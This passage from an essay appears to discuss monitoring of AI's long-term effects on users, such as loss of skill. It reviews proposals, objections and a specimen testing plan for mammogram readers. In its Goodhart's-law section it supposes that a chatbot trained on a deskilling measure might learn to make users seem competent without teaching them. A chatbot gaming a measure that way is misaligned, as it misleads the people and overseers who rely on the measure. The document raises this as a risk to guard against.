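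Some proposals for monitoring AI borrow from drug safety. After approving a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration keeps watching for harm across the population and can require new warnings or withdraw the drug. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect comparable data on AI, such as use by sector and region, and link the data to incidents and social indicators. The usage data would be valuable, because exposure is often the weakest part of a study. Drug monitoring is a less helpful model for tracking outcomes. AI systems change from year to year, unlike a pill, and slow harms produce few reports, whereas a patient who reacts badly to a drug may see a doctor.

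In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) say that outside evaluators should track adults' unaided performance, among other things. They consider a loss of judgment among people early in their careers plausible, but note that nobody has documented it systematically. They report that even in medicine, only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release.

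Researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind have made the case for following users over time. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare three methods:

- **Randomized trials** can establish causes, but people drop out or behave differently because they know someone is watching. The trials they cite lasted from three to twelve weeks.
- **Field studies** of real conversations show ordinary use, but companies hold most of the data and other events can explain a change.
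- **Simulated users** are safe and cheap, but they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal harms that are missing from the model's training data.

The paper proposes collecting conversations over long periods, along with measurements of the people involved. It doesn't report any such data or commit Google to collecting them.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, used an AI model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million on Reddit. In a check by hand, about 30% of the selected posts did not qualify. The method can pick up new complaints quickly, such as grief when a company shuts down a chatbot companion. It is unlikely to detect a loss that people haven't noticed, and a rise in complaints may only mean that people are talking about AI more.

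| Source | What it measures or would measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PISA and NAEP | Pupils' unaided skills | Running, with years between rounds |
| US Census Bureau survey | Whether firms use AI | Running |
| AI Watchman (Dai and colleagues) | What AI models refuse to write | Running, for a few models |
| Reddit analysis (Rowe and colleagues) | Harms and worries that people post about | Covers January 2025 to June 2026 |
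| Stein and colleagues | Use of AI, incidents and impacts | Proposal |
| Williams and Scurrell | Harms at each stage of life, including lost skills | Proposal |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Changes in users over months or years | Proposal |

None of these follows the same adults for years, tests them without AI and logs how much they use it.

### Objections to monitoring

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell an employer or a government. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, suggest watching aggregate patterns, such as a sudden rise in similar documents across an organisation, instead of tracking individuals. This could work for writing, but it can't show whether the people who used AI most lost the most skill, because that requires linking each person's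 use to their test scores. A few hundred volunteers are enough for that, and they need to share only how long they used AI and for what kind of task. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting participants change their consent during a study, which seems particularly important if researchers may re-score recordings ten years later.

Cost was a recurring complaint at NIST's workshops. Monitoring every user continuously would be expensive, but detecting a slow harm doesn't require it. An annual two-hour test of 400 people takes 800 hours of their time, plus the cost of supervising them. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that panels and diary studies are hard to scale up. That is a much bigger problem for a company that wants feedback on every version of a model than for a profession checking whether its members are losing a skill.

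Companies also control most data on how AI is used, and they may stop sharing it. Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of research on social media that researchers can't rely on voluntary access. Governments could require companies to report basic figures, as Stein and colleagues suggest, though companies will object that these reveal commercial secrets. Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories, but donors may not be typical users. A monitoring organization should collect its own outcome data, so that it can continue a weaker version of the study if a company stops sharing data.

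An indicator may also stop working once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Denton and colleagues describe how social media and video platforms switched from maximising clicks to maximising how long users stayed, which didn't necessarily make anyone better off. The same could happen if developers trained chatbots to score well on a measure of deskilling, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. A chatbot might learn to make users sound more competent in conversation without teaching them anything. One safeguard is to keep a second test that developers never see. Schools and employers also shouldn't be rewarded or penalised for the monitor's results, or they will teach to the test.

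### A specimen plan for mammogram readers

Radiologists who read mammograms are a good group to start with. Many are beginning to work with AI, they still need to catch what the software misses, and hospitals eventually learn which patients had cancer. Much of the method already exists in Britain's PERFORMS scheme, which has mammogram readers interpret sets of difficult cases. The numbers below are illustrative.

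| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of 60 mammograms judged correctly without AI, half of them showing cancer |
| Sample | 400 readers from 40 screening centres, each staying for four years |
| Schedule | One supervised session a year, with two rounds before the software arrives if possible |
| Exposure | Software logs showing when AI was on, which version, and how often readers changed their minds |
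| Comparison | In 20 centres chosen at random, readers record a judgment before they see the AI's marks; in the other 20 they see the marks immediately |
| Alarm | Yearly shortfalls from the baseline, less half a point each, add up to more than four points |

The plan uses four fixed sets of 60 mammograms. Each year a quarter of the readers take each set, and everyone moves to a different set the next year. Each year's average therefore covers the same 240 cases, but no reader sees a case twice. The programme should also publish cancers found and false alarms separately, because a reader could find more cancers just by calling more healthy women back.

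Every patient in the comparison still benefits from the AI, which avoids the main ethical problem. But because both groups use it, the comparison can show whether seeing the AI's marks first makes readers worse, but not the whole effect of having AI. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of eight points and are only weakly correlated within a centre (0.05), one year's test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.7 points between the groups.

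The alarm is based on a cumulative sum. If the national average normally varies by about one point from year to year, a steady loss of one point a year should set it off in the third year. An inaccurate baseline could cause frequent false alarms, so someone should check each alarm before anyone changes how they work.

The programme should write down the next steps before the first test:

1. Within three months of an alarm, statisticians check for drop-out, lower effort and changes in the test conditions, and another 200 readers take the test.
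2. If the loss is confirmed and the readers who judge first are at least three points ahead, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, every centre switches to judging first.
3. If the loss is confirmed but both groups have fallen equally, the programme gives all readers regular practice without AI while it investigates other causes, such as heavier workloads or changes in training.
4. If there is no alarm after five years, the programme reports the largest loss that the data can't rule out.
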